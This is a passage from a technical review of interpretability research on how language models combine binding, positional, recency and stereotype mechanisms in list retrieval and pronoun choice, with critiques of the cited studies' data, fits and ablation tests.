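The balance of mechanisms stayed much the same until the text was about ten times its original length. With more filler, the lexical mechanism became weaker, while answers from the positional group and answers near it both became slightly more common. At 10,000 tokens, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the weaker lexical mechanism and noisier positional one may together explain why language models often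 overlook information in the middle of long texts.

The filler test supports the three mechanisms more than it supports the fitted equation. It counts how often the model gave each mechanism's answer and shows where the other answers fell, but it doesn't give a JSS for the equation at these lengths. The learned curve for σ would also have the wrong shape for the longest texts, because it is narrow near the start of the list and widest in the middle.

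Model architecture also changes the balance. All nine models in the original study apply rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes the distance between tokens, in the same way in every layer. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the three-way swap on 22 models, including nine hybrids that vary or omit this encoding in some layers. They used the same ten tasks, which make 29 variants when each target position counts separately.

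Position had the largest share of the three mechanisms in all 13 standard models, but the lexical or reflexive mechanism had the largest share in all nine hybrids. Position's share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma-4 model. But the least positional standard model, Llama-3.1-8B, differed little from the most positional hybrid, Command R7B. Position's share was about 37% in the first and about 35% in the second, based on the ratios that Enouen and Galhotra report.

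These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that differed only in how they handle attention and position. Limiting half of the layers to nearby tokens didn't reduce the role of position. When they also removed the position encoding from the remaining layers, the positional share of answers on the boxes task was 10.0%, compared with 17.6% for the standard design. The lexical mechanism was dominant in all of these small models, which fits that task's general bias towards lexical retrieval. The three terms of the equation may therefore apply widely, but their weights depend on the architecture, the task and the place in the list.

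## Do binding, recency and stereotype together explain pronoun choice?

Trinley and colleagues fitted a similar weighted equation to pronoun choice, with one term each for group binding, recency and stereotype. They report that the three terms together account for 91 to 99.5% of the behaviour of ten language models. Unlike the list mechanisms, these three can conflict in ordinary text, and only binding reliably gives the right answer.

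### One sentence about somebody else

The passages come from RUFF, a dataset of more than five million passages that Gautam, Bingert and colleagues built from templates in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024). The first sentence introduces a person with one of 60 occupations and gives them a pronoun. Up to five distractor sentences then describe somebody else with a different pronoun, and the last sentence has a blank for a pronoun that can only refer to the person introduced first. People find this easy. One of the authors and an annotator each filled in 600 blanks, and both were right 99.8% of the time.

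One distractor sentence lowered the models' accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. To find out why, Gautam and colleagues sorted the errors. A wrong answer could repeat the distractor's pronoun, or it could be the pronoun the model chooses for that occupation when it is given only the last sentence. Excluding cases where these two coincide, 74 to 93% of errors were of one kind or the other. Much of this could be chance, because RUFF has four sets of pronouns, and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones could already reach 67%. In most models, repeating the distractor was the more common error.

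These counts can't show how the models reach correct answers. Gautam and colleagues point out that the first pronoun in a RUFF passage is always the correct one, so a model that repeats it would get a perfect score.

Trinley and colleagues tested ten models on passages with either no distractor or one. The only pronouns were "he", "she" and "they", so a random guess would be right a third of the time. All ten models were less accurate with a distractor, by 20.5 points on average. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 48.8%, while OLMo-2-13B's fell only from 71.4% to 63.6%.

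They presented each passage as a multiple-choice question, with the three pronouns listed in random order before the response. "Recency" here refers to the last pronoun in the passage, although the last option on the list is the most recent pronoun in the prompt.

### Three datasets to separate three mechanisms

The three datasets that Trinley and colleagues built to tell the mechanisms apart have 14,400 items each. In each one, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source passage and the third predicts a different one. Their examples all concern the technician, whose stereotypical pronoun is "he":

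| Dataset | Pronoun in the source passage | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding and recency agree | she | she | she | he |
| Binding and stereotype agree | he | he | she | he |
| Recency and stereotype agree | she | she | he | he |

The recency column doesn't seem to match the examples. Each source passage mentions only the technician, so its one pronoun is also its most recent. But in the second and third rows, the recency value differs from that pronoun and matches the distractor's pronoun in the base passage. The examples may leave out a sentence about a second person. If they are complete and recency comes from the source, then all three mechanisms give the same pronoun in the second dataset, the third dataset is the same as the first, and no dataset separates binding from recency.

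The stereotype column is also a problem because the base and source share an occupation in these examples. Copying the stereotype variable therefore replaces "he" with "he", which the hypothesis predicts will leave the answer unchanged. Pairs with a nurse in one passage and a technician in the other would be a better test.

### What the subspace search found

For six of the smaller models, Trinley and colleagues ran Boundless DAS at a range of layers and kept the best layer for each mechanism. IIA ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 for binding, from 0.64 to 1.00 for recency, and from 0.60 to 0.90 for stereotype. The mechanism with the highest IIA varied by model. It was binding in OLMo-2-7B (0.94) and stereotype in Qwen2.5-7B (0.84), while binding and recency tied at 1.00 in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers conclude that every mechanism is recoverable somewhere in the network.

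That reading is generous, since they report no scores for random rotations and chose each layer by its score on the evaluation set. The evaluation set for this search may also have been small, since 16 of the 18 best scores are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 examples. With 50 examples, a score of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06, and the highest of 16 such independent scores would average about 0.81.

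The researchers take differences in the mechanisms' best layers as a first sign that the mechanisms have separate representations. In Llama-3.1-8B, though, all three peaked at layer 8. For OLMo-2-7B, the paper gives three different sets of best layers for binding, recency and stereotype: 8, 6 and 0 in the main text; 14, 16 and 14 in one table; and 8, 0 and 6 in another.

They then trained DAS on each diagnostic dataset in full:

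| Mechanisms that agree | Hypothesis | Llama-8B | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B | OLMo-13B | Gemma-9B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, recency | Binding | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| | Recency | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| | Stereotype | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Binding, stereotype | Binding | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
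| | Recency | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| | Stereotype | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Recency, stereotype | Binding | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| | Recency | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| | Stereotype | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

No mechanism scores highest in every case, and Trinley and colleagues infer from this that more than one mechanism drives pronoun choice. But each mechanism is scored separately, so the scores don't show how much of the model's behaviour each one explains. They also call stereotype the strongest mechanism in Gemma-2-9B in the text, but in their table recency scores higher than stereotype on two of the datasets and ties with it on the third.

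The design allows a check on how reliable these scores are. When two mechanisms predict the same pronoun for every swap, DAS is learning to produce the same answers from the same pairs, so at the same layer the two scores should differ only by chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, where all the mechanisms are at layer 8, the matching pairs of scores are 0.59 and 0.68, 0.58 and 0.59, and 0.71 and 0.69. This reasonable agreement suggests ignoring differences of less than about 0.1. In Gemma-2-9B, however, binding and recency are both at layer 10 and should score the same on the first dataset, but binding scores 0.60 and recency 1.00, a difference the paper does not explain.

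### Do the subspaces differ?

A better test of whether the mechanisms are separate is to freeze a rotation after training and try it on the other datasets. Trinley and colleagues did this with one rotation per mechanism in each of the six models.

The recency rotation scored differently from the binding and stereotype rotations. It had the highest score in all six models on the dataset designed to isolate recency, from 0.68 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.99 in Gemma-2-9B, and the lowest in all six on the dataset designed to isolate stereotype. The binding and stereotype scores rose and fell together, differing by 0.08 on average over the 18 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.33 for binding and recency.

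Trinley and colleagues say binding and stereotype behave like one overlapping subspace, but their conclusion still refers to three separable subspaces. The transfer scores support at most two. On the dataset designed to isolate binding, the recency rotation scored best in four models, the stereotype rotation in two, and the binding rotation in none.

Similar scores don't prove that two subspaces overlap, because separate subspaces could have similar effects on the same swaps. To test for overlap, one could measure the angles between the subspaces, or swap both and see whether the second adds to the effect of the first.

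### The weighted equation

The researchers then combined the mechanisms. If *g*, *r* and *s* are the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict, the score for pronoun *a* is

$$\text{logit}(a)=w_G\,\mathbf 1\{a=g\}+w_R[r]\,\mathbf 1\{a=r\}+w_S[s]\,\mathbf 1\{a=s\}.$$

Binding has a single weight, while recency and stereotype each have three, one for every pronoun they might predict. Training adjusts the seven weights to reduce the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the mixture's probabilities and the network's.

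In the technician passage, binding predicts "they", recency predicts "she" and stereotype predicts "he". With invented weights of 0.69 for binding, 1.10 for recency and 1.61 for stereotype, the equation gives "they" 20%, "she" 30% and "he" 50%. If the customer were also "he" and recency kept the same weight, the recency and stereotype weights would add together, raising the probability of "he" to 83%.

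The table gives the similarity (JSS) for the full equation and for versions with terms removed:

| Model | All three | No binding | No recency | No stereotype | Binding only | Recency only | Stereotype only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.932 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.936 | 0.889 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.908 | 0.960 | 0.991 |
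| OLMo-2-7B | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.943 | 0.945 | 0.884 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.959 | 0.946 | 0.928 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.946 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.962 | 0.954 | 0.898 | 0.926 | 0.915 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.871 | 0.859 | 0.700 | 0.856 | 0.870 |
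| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.964 | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.936 | 0.864 | 0.935 | 0.947 |

In eight of the ten models, the score drops furthest when both recency and stereotype are missing. The drop is largest in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing binding usually makes little difference, and in OLMo-2-13B the score rises from 0.953 to 0.975 without it. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype, while binding contributes little and can add noise.

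Their "91 to 99.5%" is the range of similarity scores in the first column, with no uniform guess for comparison. These scores don't measure the share of answers predicted or of behaviour explained.

### A stereotype that is always "he"

A model's stereotype for an occupation is the pronoun it prefers when there is no context. OLMo-2-1B prefers "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse and receptionist. A stereotype should depend on the occupation, so this is a general preference for "he".

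Removing the other two terms leaves the equation for OLMo-2-1B with a single weight, which adds the same amount to "he" on every input. The equation then gives the same three probabilities whatever the passage contains, yet it scores 0.991. The full equation has the best score in the study, 0.995, which is only 0.004 higher.

OLMo-2-1B's pronoun choice does depend on the passage. When a passage with a distractor called for "she", the model chose "she" 61.9% of the time, which would never happen with a fixed preference for "he". That figure comes from ordinary runs and the similarity scores from runs after a swap, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a fixed guess can score high on similarity even when the network's answer changes with the passage. Suppose a network gives "he" 42%, "she" 34% and "they" 24% on one passage, and "he" 34%, "she" 42% and "they" 24% on another. A fixed guess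 of 38%, 31% and 31% scores 0.996 on the first passage and 0.990 on the second, even though it favours "he" on the second and the network favours "she". Reporting how often the equation picks the network's top answer would have revealed such misses.

Other models have the same problem to varying degrees:

| Model | Most common stereotype | "He" correct | "She" correct | "They" correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
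| OLMo-2-1B | he, 60 of 60 occupations | 62.5% | 61.9% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | he, 59 of 60 | 90.5% | 34.5% | 3.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | she, 55 of 60 | 98.8% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | he, 34 of 60 | 33.3% | 24.4% | 97.0% |

The last three columns give accuracy with one distractor, broken down by correct pronoun. Qwen2.5-7B seems to lean towards "he" with or without context. This makes it a poor example of stereotyping, although Trinley and colleagues single it out as a model in which stereotype is dominant and removing the stereotype term worsens the fit.

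OLMo-2-7B's supposed stereotype is nearly always "she", but in context the model does best by far when the answer is "he". Llama-3.1-8B prefers "they" for only 6 of the 60 occupations, yet it rarely misses "they" in a passage. The preferences these models show without context don't look like the ones that operate in context.

The stereotype term could still improve the fit for OLMo-2-7B, because the weights can be negative. A negative weight on "she" would raise "he" and "they" on most inputs, the opposite of what the stereotype hypothesis claims. The paper doesn't report the fitted weights, so readers can't check their signs.

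A model's general preference for one pronoun also biases the comparison against binding. The recency and stereotype terms have separate weights for "he", "she" and "they", so they can absorb part of that preference, but the binding term can't because it has one weight for all three. Removing the recency and stereotype terms leaves an equation with a single weight and no way to represent the preference. The large drop in Qwen2.5-7B may reflect this more than any reliance on recency or stereotypes.

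To fix this, one could add a constant for each pronoun, fit the equation with only those constants, and then measure how much adding each mechanism improves the fit.

### When adding a term makes the fit worse

The full equation is the same as the version without binding when the binding weight is zero, so its best fit can't be worse than that version's best fit to the same data. Yet for OLMo-2-13B the full equation scores 0.953, below both the version without binding (0.975) and binding alone (0.959). Binding and recency together score 0.931, lower than either alone. The score for Llama-3.1-8B also rises, but by less, when either binding or recency is removed.

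Training may have stopped before it reached the best weights, or the scores could come from held-out data, where an extra term can worsen the fit by overfitting the training data. Trinley and colleagues describe an 80/20 split for training DAS but none for the mixture. Seven weights would hardly overfit thousands of separate swaps, but they might if the researchers averaged the probabilities for each combination of *g*, *r* and *s*, because there are at most 27 combinations, and only nine in OLMo-2-1B.

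In both cases, the rise shows that the reported weights aren't the best ones for the reported score, not that binding adds noise inside OLMo-2-13B. If the fitting can miss by 0.022, most of the differences the table reports for removing a single term are too small to interpret. The upper limits on a uniform guess that one can derive from the binding-only column are also less reliable.

If the table is taken at face value, binding also doesn't consistently rank last. It is the best single term in OLMo-2-13B, and in Gemma-2-27B removing it causes a larger drop (0.024) than removing recency (0.014) or stereotype (0.022).

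### A mixture without the subspaces

To measure the probabilities for the equation, Trinley and colleagues replaced the whole residual stream at the final token, with no rotation, rather than the three subspaces that DAS found. They used DAS only to choose the layer, and only for the smaller models. Swapping the whole state can't change recency while leaving binding and stereotype alone, so the equation has to separate the three contributions statistically, from passages in which *g*, *r* and *s* differ.

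For the largest models, a full DAS search would have taken too much computation, so the researchers picked the last layer at which the base passage's pronoun still dominated after the swap. They describe this as the point just before the intervention takes effect. If so, the measured probabilities come largely from the ordinary run on the base passage. Fitting them with three labels then describes how the model's answers vary with the text, which one could do without examining the model's internals.

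Three of the large models use layer 0 for at least one mechanism. Every prompt ends with the same token, and at layer 0 its representation contains little or no information from the passage, so a swap there should have almost no effect. Trinley and colleagues also don't explain how they combine the results when the three mechanisms use different layers, although the equation predicts a single set of probabilities.

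The IIA scores therefore concern learned parts of the internal state, one mechanism at a time, while the similarity scores concern the whole state or, in the largest models, nearly ordinary behaviour. Neither set of scores tests whether the learned parts together produce the model's probabilities. That test would require swapping in the recency subspace from one source and the binding subspace from another, then comparing the result with the equation's prediction.

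### Two copying routes

The last experiment is a search for the components that carry out the mechanisms. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens separately. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified two kinds of head that copy text. Token-level heads copy individual tokens and are vital for repeating nonsense strings, while concept-level heads copy whole words and handle tasks such as translation. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word.

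Trinley and colleagues propose that recency uses the token-level route and simply repeats a pronoun. Binding and stereotype would use the concept-level route to retrieve a unit made of an occupation and its pronoun. They looked for the heads behind each route using 50 pairs of passages, then set the outputs of those heads to zero, in order of rank, on 50 new passages:

| Model | Concept-level heads removed | Accuracy before and after | Token-level heads removed | Accuracy before and after |
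|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00, 0.96 | 21 | 0.48, 0.76 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94, 0.16 | 72 | 0.80, 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80, 0.16 | 41 | 0.34, 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98, 0.70 | 61 | 0.68, 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98, 0.86 | 49 | 0.80, 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88, 0.30 | 1 | 0.46, 0.90 |

A few concept-level heads clearly matter in some models. Removing the selected heads from OLMo-2-1B lowered accuracy by 0.78, to 0.16, whereas removing 11 random heads lowered it by only 0.07. An accuracy of 0.16 is well below the third expected from random choice, so something else in the network must be pushing the model towards a wrong pronoun, which fits the idea of a competing route.

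The token-level results are more mixed. Trinley and colleagues conclude that this route is spread over many heads, because they had to remove a large number to lower accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, removing the heads raised accuracy, which they interpret as binding determining the choice once recency is removed. But in Qwen2.5-7B, removing just one head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, which does not fit a distributed route. The paper also reports changes of +0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.36 for OLMo-2-7B, but its before-and-after figures give +0.28 and −0.26.

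A more basic difficulty is how they chose the heads. For each head, they copied its output from a "clean" passage into the run on a "corrupt" one, which has the same sentences in a different order, and measured how much this raised the probability of one pronoun. In their examples, the technician is "he" and the customer is "she":

| Dataset | Order in the clean passage | Order in the corrupt passage | Pronoun measured |
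|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-level | he, she | she, he | he |
| Token-level | she, he | he, she | she |

In both datasets, the measured pronoun comes first in the clean passage and last in the corrupt one. A head that always favours the first pronoun would therefore score highly on both. A head that copies the most recent pronoun would push the probability in the wrong direction. A head that ties "he" to the technician would favour "he" equally in both orders, so copying its output would change little. Binding heads might still stand out if they have a stronger effect when another person intervenes, but the measure doesn't select for binding specifically.

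The clean and corrupt columns may be reversed for the token-level dataset. The test would then select heads that copy the most recent pronoun, and the improvement in Qwen2.5-7B would make sense. If the examples are correct, the technician's pronoun is also the most recent one in the clean token-level passages, so a model that gets those wrong isn't choosing the most recent pronoun. Reversing the columns wouldn't fix the concept-level dataset, where a head that copies the first pronoun would still score best.

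The experiment also doesn't vary the stereotype. In the concept-level example, "he" is both the technician's pronoun in the passage and the stereotypical one. A model could give a purely stereotypical answer without using any pronoun from the passage, so it isn't obvious what the heads would copy. The claim that binding and stereotype share a route is inferred from their similar transfer scores.

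### Other pronouns, languages and models

Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that their material is narrow. RUFF's templates allow tightly matched pairs but may not resemble how people refer to each other in real texts. Adding more distractors might change the balance between the mechanisms. They left out newer pronouns such as "xe" because models usually split them into several tokens, so the results don't extend to people who use those pronouns. They also tested only instruction-tuned models that read from left to right. Models trained to reason step by step make different mistakes with pronouns and may use different mechanisms.

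The study is also limited to English, and the researchers suggest that models might use entirely different mechanisms in languages with richer grammar. German is a natural test because it marks gender on nouns and articles as well as pronouns. In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) built a German version of the task and found that distractors generally hurt performance there too. Models that read a text in both directions, such as BERT, handled them better in German than in English, which Mewes and colleagues attribute to grammatical gender.

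They also found that a model's occupational stereotypes in one grammatical case correlated poorly with those in another. If this is also true in English, even a model whose preferences vary by occupation may have no single stereotypical pronoun for "technician". The equation's *s* would then depend on which sentence the researchers used to measure it.

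## Does the network choose one mechanism per input or run several at once?

The equations for lists and pronouns both add mechanisms together, although both papers present them as following Pîslar and colleagues, whose models switch, deactivating every mechanism except the selected one. In the list equation, all three mechanisms add to the score of some answer on every input, even though Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a model that "modulates between the mechanisms conditional on the input", which sounds like switching.

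Trinley and colleagues conclude that the pronoun mechanisms are all active at once and that the outcome depends on which one wins. In their equation, however, a mechanism that loses still raises the probability of the pronoun it predicts.

### What each claim predicts for one run

If *j*(*x*) is the mechanism that a switching model selects for input *x*, the probability of answer *a* is

$$P(a\mid x)=P_{j(x)}(a\mid x).$$

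A weighted model adds a score *s_m* from every mechanism *m* and then applies a softmax:

$$P(a\mid x)=\operatorname{softmax}_a\Big(\sum_m w_m(x)\,s_m(a\mid x)\Big).$$

If the weights can depend on the input in any way, the second formula includes the first, because all the weights but one could be zero. The fitted equations are less flexible. In the pronoun equation, binding has the same weight on every input, so it can't be decisive for one passage and have no weight in the next.

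The test described earlier distinguishes the two claims most clearly. Changing the pronoun that a losing mechanism predicts shifts the probabilities only if the network runs several mechanisms at once and weights their predictions.

The network's confidence in an answer doesn't show whether one mechanism or several produced it. If binding adds 10 to the logit of "they" and recency adds 6 to that of "she", the network gives "they" a probability of 98%, even though both mechanisms are active. A single mechanism can also produce an uncertain answer, as the positional mechanism does in the middle of a list.

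### What an average hides

Suppose that over 100 swaps a network gives "they" an average probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4. Every run could have been divided 60/40. Or the network could have been certain of "they" in 60 runs and certain of "she" in the other 40. An equation fitted to the average can't distinguish these cases:

| | Every run divided | Every run certain |
|---|---|---|
| Average probabilities | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
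| JSS of a fixed 0.6/0.4 prediction with the average | 1 | 1 |
| Its average JSS with the separate runs | 1 | 0.70 |
| Average entropy of a run, in bits | 0.97 | 0 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted their equation to averages of 150 swaps. The three groups selected by position, name and pointer were the same in all 150, but the items in the lists differed. If the network chose its mechanism according to those groups, all 150 runs would use the same mechanism, and the choice would still be visible in the average. If the choice depended on a property of the items, such as how common a name is, averaging would hide it. The good fit is therefore evidence against some kinds of switching, but it doesn't establish that the three mechanisms contribute to the same run.

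Trinley and colleagues don't state whether they fitted separate runs or averages. If the network puts all its probability on "they" in 60% of runs and on "she" in the rest, no fixed prediction can score much above 0.70 against the separate runs. Their scores of up to 0.995 would therefore rule out a split like this among passages for which the three mechanisms make the same predictions, but only if the scores came from separate runs.

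### Looking at separate runs

The simplest check is the entropy of each run, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability:

$$H(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a).$$

It is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for an even division between two answers. For *n* runs with probabilities *p*₁ to *p_n* and average *p̄*, the entropy of the average has two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1n\sum_i H(p_i)+\frac1n\sum_i\sum_a p_i(a)\log_2\frac{p_i(a)}{\bar p(a)}.$$

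The first part is the uncertainty within runs, and the second is the difference between runs. The total is 0.97 bits in both columns of the table, but it comes entirely from the first part when every run is divided and entirely from the second when every run is certain.

A large second part suggests switching but doesn't prove it. In a weighted network, the logit of "they" minus the logit of "she" might vary across passages, following a bell curve with a mean of 1.27 and a standard deviation of 5. "They" would then be the more likely word in 60% of passages, and in about two thirds of passages the more likely word would have a probability above 90%. These results look like switching, but a plot of the logit differences would show a single peak around 1.27. A network that switched between two confident mechanisms would produce two peaks, one on each side of zero.

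A network that adds the contributions of its mechanisms can still produce two peaks in the logit differences. In the earlier example of a weighted network, binding outweighed recency by 1 in the shorter passages and fell short by 1 in the longer ones, so the differences would cluster at 1 and −1. To tell this network from one that switches between mechanisms, we have to intervene on each mechanism separately.

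### Swapping two states separately and together

Suppose binding predicts "they" and recency predicts "she" in the base, and the other way round in the source. If each mechanism has its own place in the network, we can swap either state alone or both. The table gives the logit of "they" minus the logit of "she", with invented weights of 2 for binding and 1 for recency in the weighted network, and 3 for whichever mechanism the switching network selects:

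| Network | No swap | Binding only | Recency only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 1 | −3 | 3 | −1 |
| Switching, binding selected | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Switching, recency selected | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of the two switching runs | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

Both single swaps change the difference in the weighted network, but only one does in each switching run. The separate effects add up to the joint effect in every row, so we can't tell the networks apart by checking that alone. In the first row, for example, the swaps change the difference by −4 and +2 separately and by −2 together.

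The last row exactly matches what a weighted network would give if binding and recency each had a weight of 1.5. Averaging would therefore spoil this test too, so researchers need to compare all four results for the same pair of passages. The alignments must also be separate, and the overlapping scores for binding and stereotype suggest that they may not be for pronouns.

If the joint effect of two mechanisms differs from the sum of their separate effects, the state of one changes how much the other contributes. The boosting and suppression in entity retrieval may be an example, although the published measurements of them are averages.

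### A recalled fact against the context

In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu, Jin and colleagues put two mechanisms in conflict by giving language models 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can copy "Google" from the context or recall "Apple" from training. GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of cases.

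Most attention heads with a strong influence on the outcome raised the logit of the false, copied answer, "Google". Two heads attended to "Google" and lowered its logit. They accounted for about 70% of all the contributions that favoured the fact, "Apple", though they hardly promoted "Apple" itself. When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they multiplied the heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share rose from 4% to 50%.

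This is fairly good evidence that opposing contributions occur in the same run. Copying won on nearly every prompt, so the heads that worked against it must mostly have done so in runs that it won. It is weaker evidence that recall was active in those runs. A factual "win" here means only that "Apple" scored higher than "Google", and pushing "Google" down far enough would produce that result even if the network recalled nothing. We would also want to know whether "Apple" scored higher than other companies, such as Microsoft.

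Ortu and colleagues had intended to use only prompts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. When reproducing the study, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* that GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. In the rest, there may have been little recall to compete with copying. After filtering the prompts properly, they reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 small and in Pythia 6.9B, the larger model from the original study.

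In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, one head strongly promoted the copied answer, while many heads contributed to the factual one. The logit of the false answer also dropped markedly when the second sentence of the prompt was a question instead of a repetition. Dotsinski and colleagues also found that some subjects contain the correct answer. In those prompts, a model could produce the "recalled" fact by copying it from the subject, so two competing answers don't necessarily come from two different mechanisms.

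*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) reports that rescaling a single "memory" head increased answers from the context by 60% on questions about world capitals. The same change didn't work on a dataset covering many subjects, where it produced more invalid answers. The head seems to encode mainly geography. In a weighted model, a weight for "recall" may therefore describe different components for different topics, and a weight fitted on capitals may be of little use for questions about companies.

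### Answers that need several contributions

In these contests, each mechanism promotes its own answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes several distinct mechanisms that, on a small dataset of facts, could not produce the answer alone but did so when their contributions were added together. The paper calls this the additive motif and suggests that it makes recall more robust.

An invented example shows why this counts against switching. Asked which country the Colosseum is in, a network might combine one mechanism that promotes things associated with the Colosseum and another that promotes countries:

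| Answer | Associated with the Colosseum | Is a country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The network outputs "Italy", although neither mechanism ranks it first. If the network selected one mechanism, it would output "Rome" or "France". This result is stronger evidence that the network adds the mechanisms' contributions than a probability split between answers would be, provided that no third mechanism favours "Italy" by itself.

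*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) makes a similar case for arithmetic, which it attributes to a "bag of heuristics". One of its example neurons, in layer 30, belongs to two heuristics, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for the digits "005". The numbers this neuron promotes most include "5", "05" and "005", but also "948" and "891". A rule that only places the result between 4 and 6 doesn't determine whether it is 4, 5 or 6, so other rules would have to contribute to the same run.

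It is less clear whether the two copying routes that Feucht and colleagues identified both contribute to the same run. Models paraphrase when the token-level heads are disabled, so the route that copies whole words can evidently produce an answer without them. That route might also contribute in the intact network, or it might become important only after the heads are disabled. A first check would be to measure the probability that the intact network assigns to the paraphrase. If that probability were 30%, for example, the whole-word route would probably be contributing even when the token-level heads are active.

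### Why separate effects need not add up

The obvious way to see whether a second mechanism takes over is to remove the first. The difficulty is that the effect of removing a component depends on what the rest of the network does:

| How two components work | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add to the answer separately | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| B needs A's output | −3 | −3 | −3 |
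| Either can do the whole job | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The numbers are invented changes in a logit difference. Adding the separate effects counts the same loss twice in the second row and misses the loss in the third. The difference between the joint effect and this sum is an interaction.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured such interactions in GPT-2 small. In their task, a sentence mentions two people and repeats one name, and the model should continue with the other, as in "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to". The score is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. To remove an attention head, they replaced its output with its output on a prompt in which no name is repeated. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts.

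Earlier researchers had identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task. Removing those 26 lowered the score by 4.75 on average, and removing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Removing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, which is much less than the sum of the two separate effects (6.19) and less than the effect of removing the circuit alone. The 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, but without it they push the network towards the wrong name. Removing every head did less damage than removing only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

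A transformer's heads add their outputs to the residual stream, but later layers process the total non-linearly, so contributions that add at one layer may not add at the output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect of several components is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction for every group of two or more. Three mechanisms have four such groups, and 26 heads have about 67 million.

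The interaction between a component and the rest of the network provably vanishes if the later layers respond linearly. Otherwise, its maximum size depends on how much switching between the two prompts changes the network's state. Interactions were small when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, and much larger when the names were replaced by unrelated ones. The pronoun passages often differ in only one or two words, so a test on them could find that the mechanisms' effects add, even if the mechanisms would interact under a larger change.

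The choice of measure can create interactions too. Suppose two mechanisms add 2 and 1 to the logit of the same answer, and that logit starts equal to the logit of the only alternative. The first mechanism alone raises the answer's probability from 50% to 88%, the second alone raises it to 73%, and both together raise it to 95%. The separate gains of 38 and 23 points sum to 61, but the joint gain is only 45, so the mechanisms interact when measured by probability even though their effects on the logit add exactly.

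### When another route takes over

A removal test can be misleading. Removing head 9 in layer 9, which copies the right name, lowered the score by only 0.294, so the head ranked twelfth by removal alone. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also ran the network on the prompt without a repeated name and restored only this head's output from the ordinary prompt. That raised the score by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. The removal effect minus the restoration effect, −2.281, is the interaction between the head and the rest of the network.

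The usual explanation for such a result, that backup heads step in, is true of only some heads. Head 2 in layer 10 contributed 0.05 in the intact network and 0.31 after the main name-copying heads were removed. But three of the four heads that earlier researchers had thought most similar to the name-copying heads contributed about the same in both cases, so they were already active before the removal and did not take over after it.

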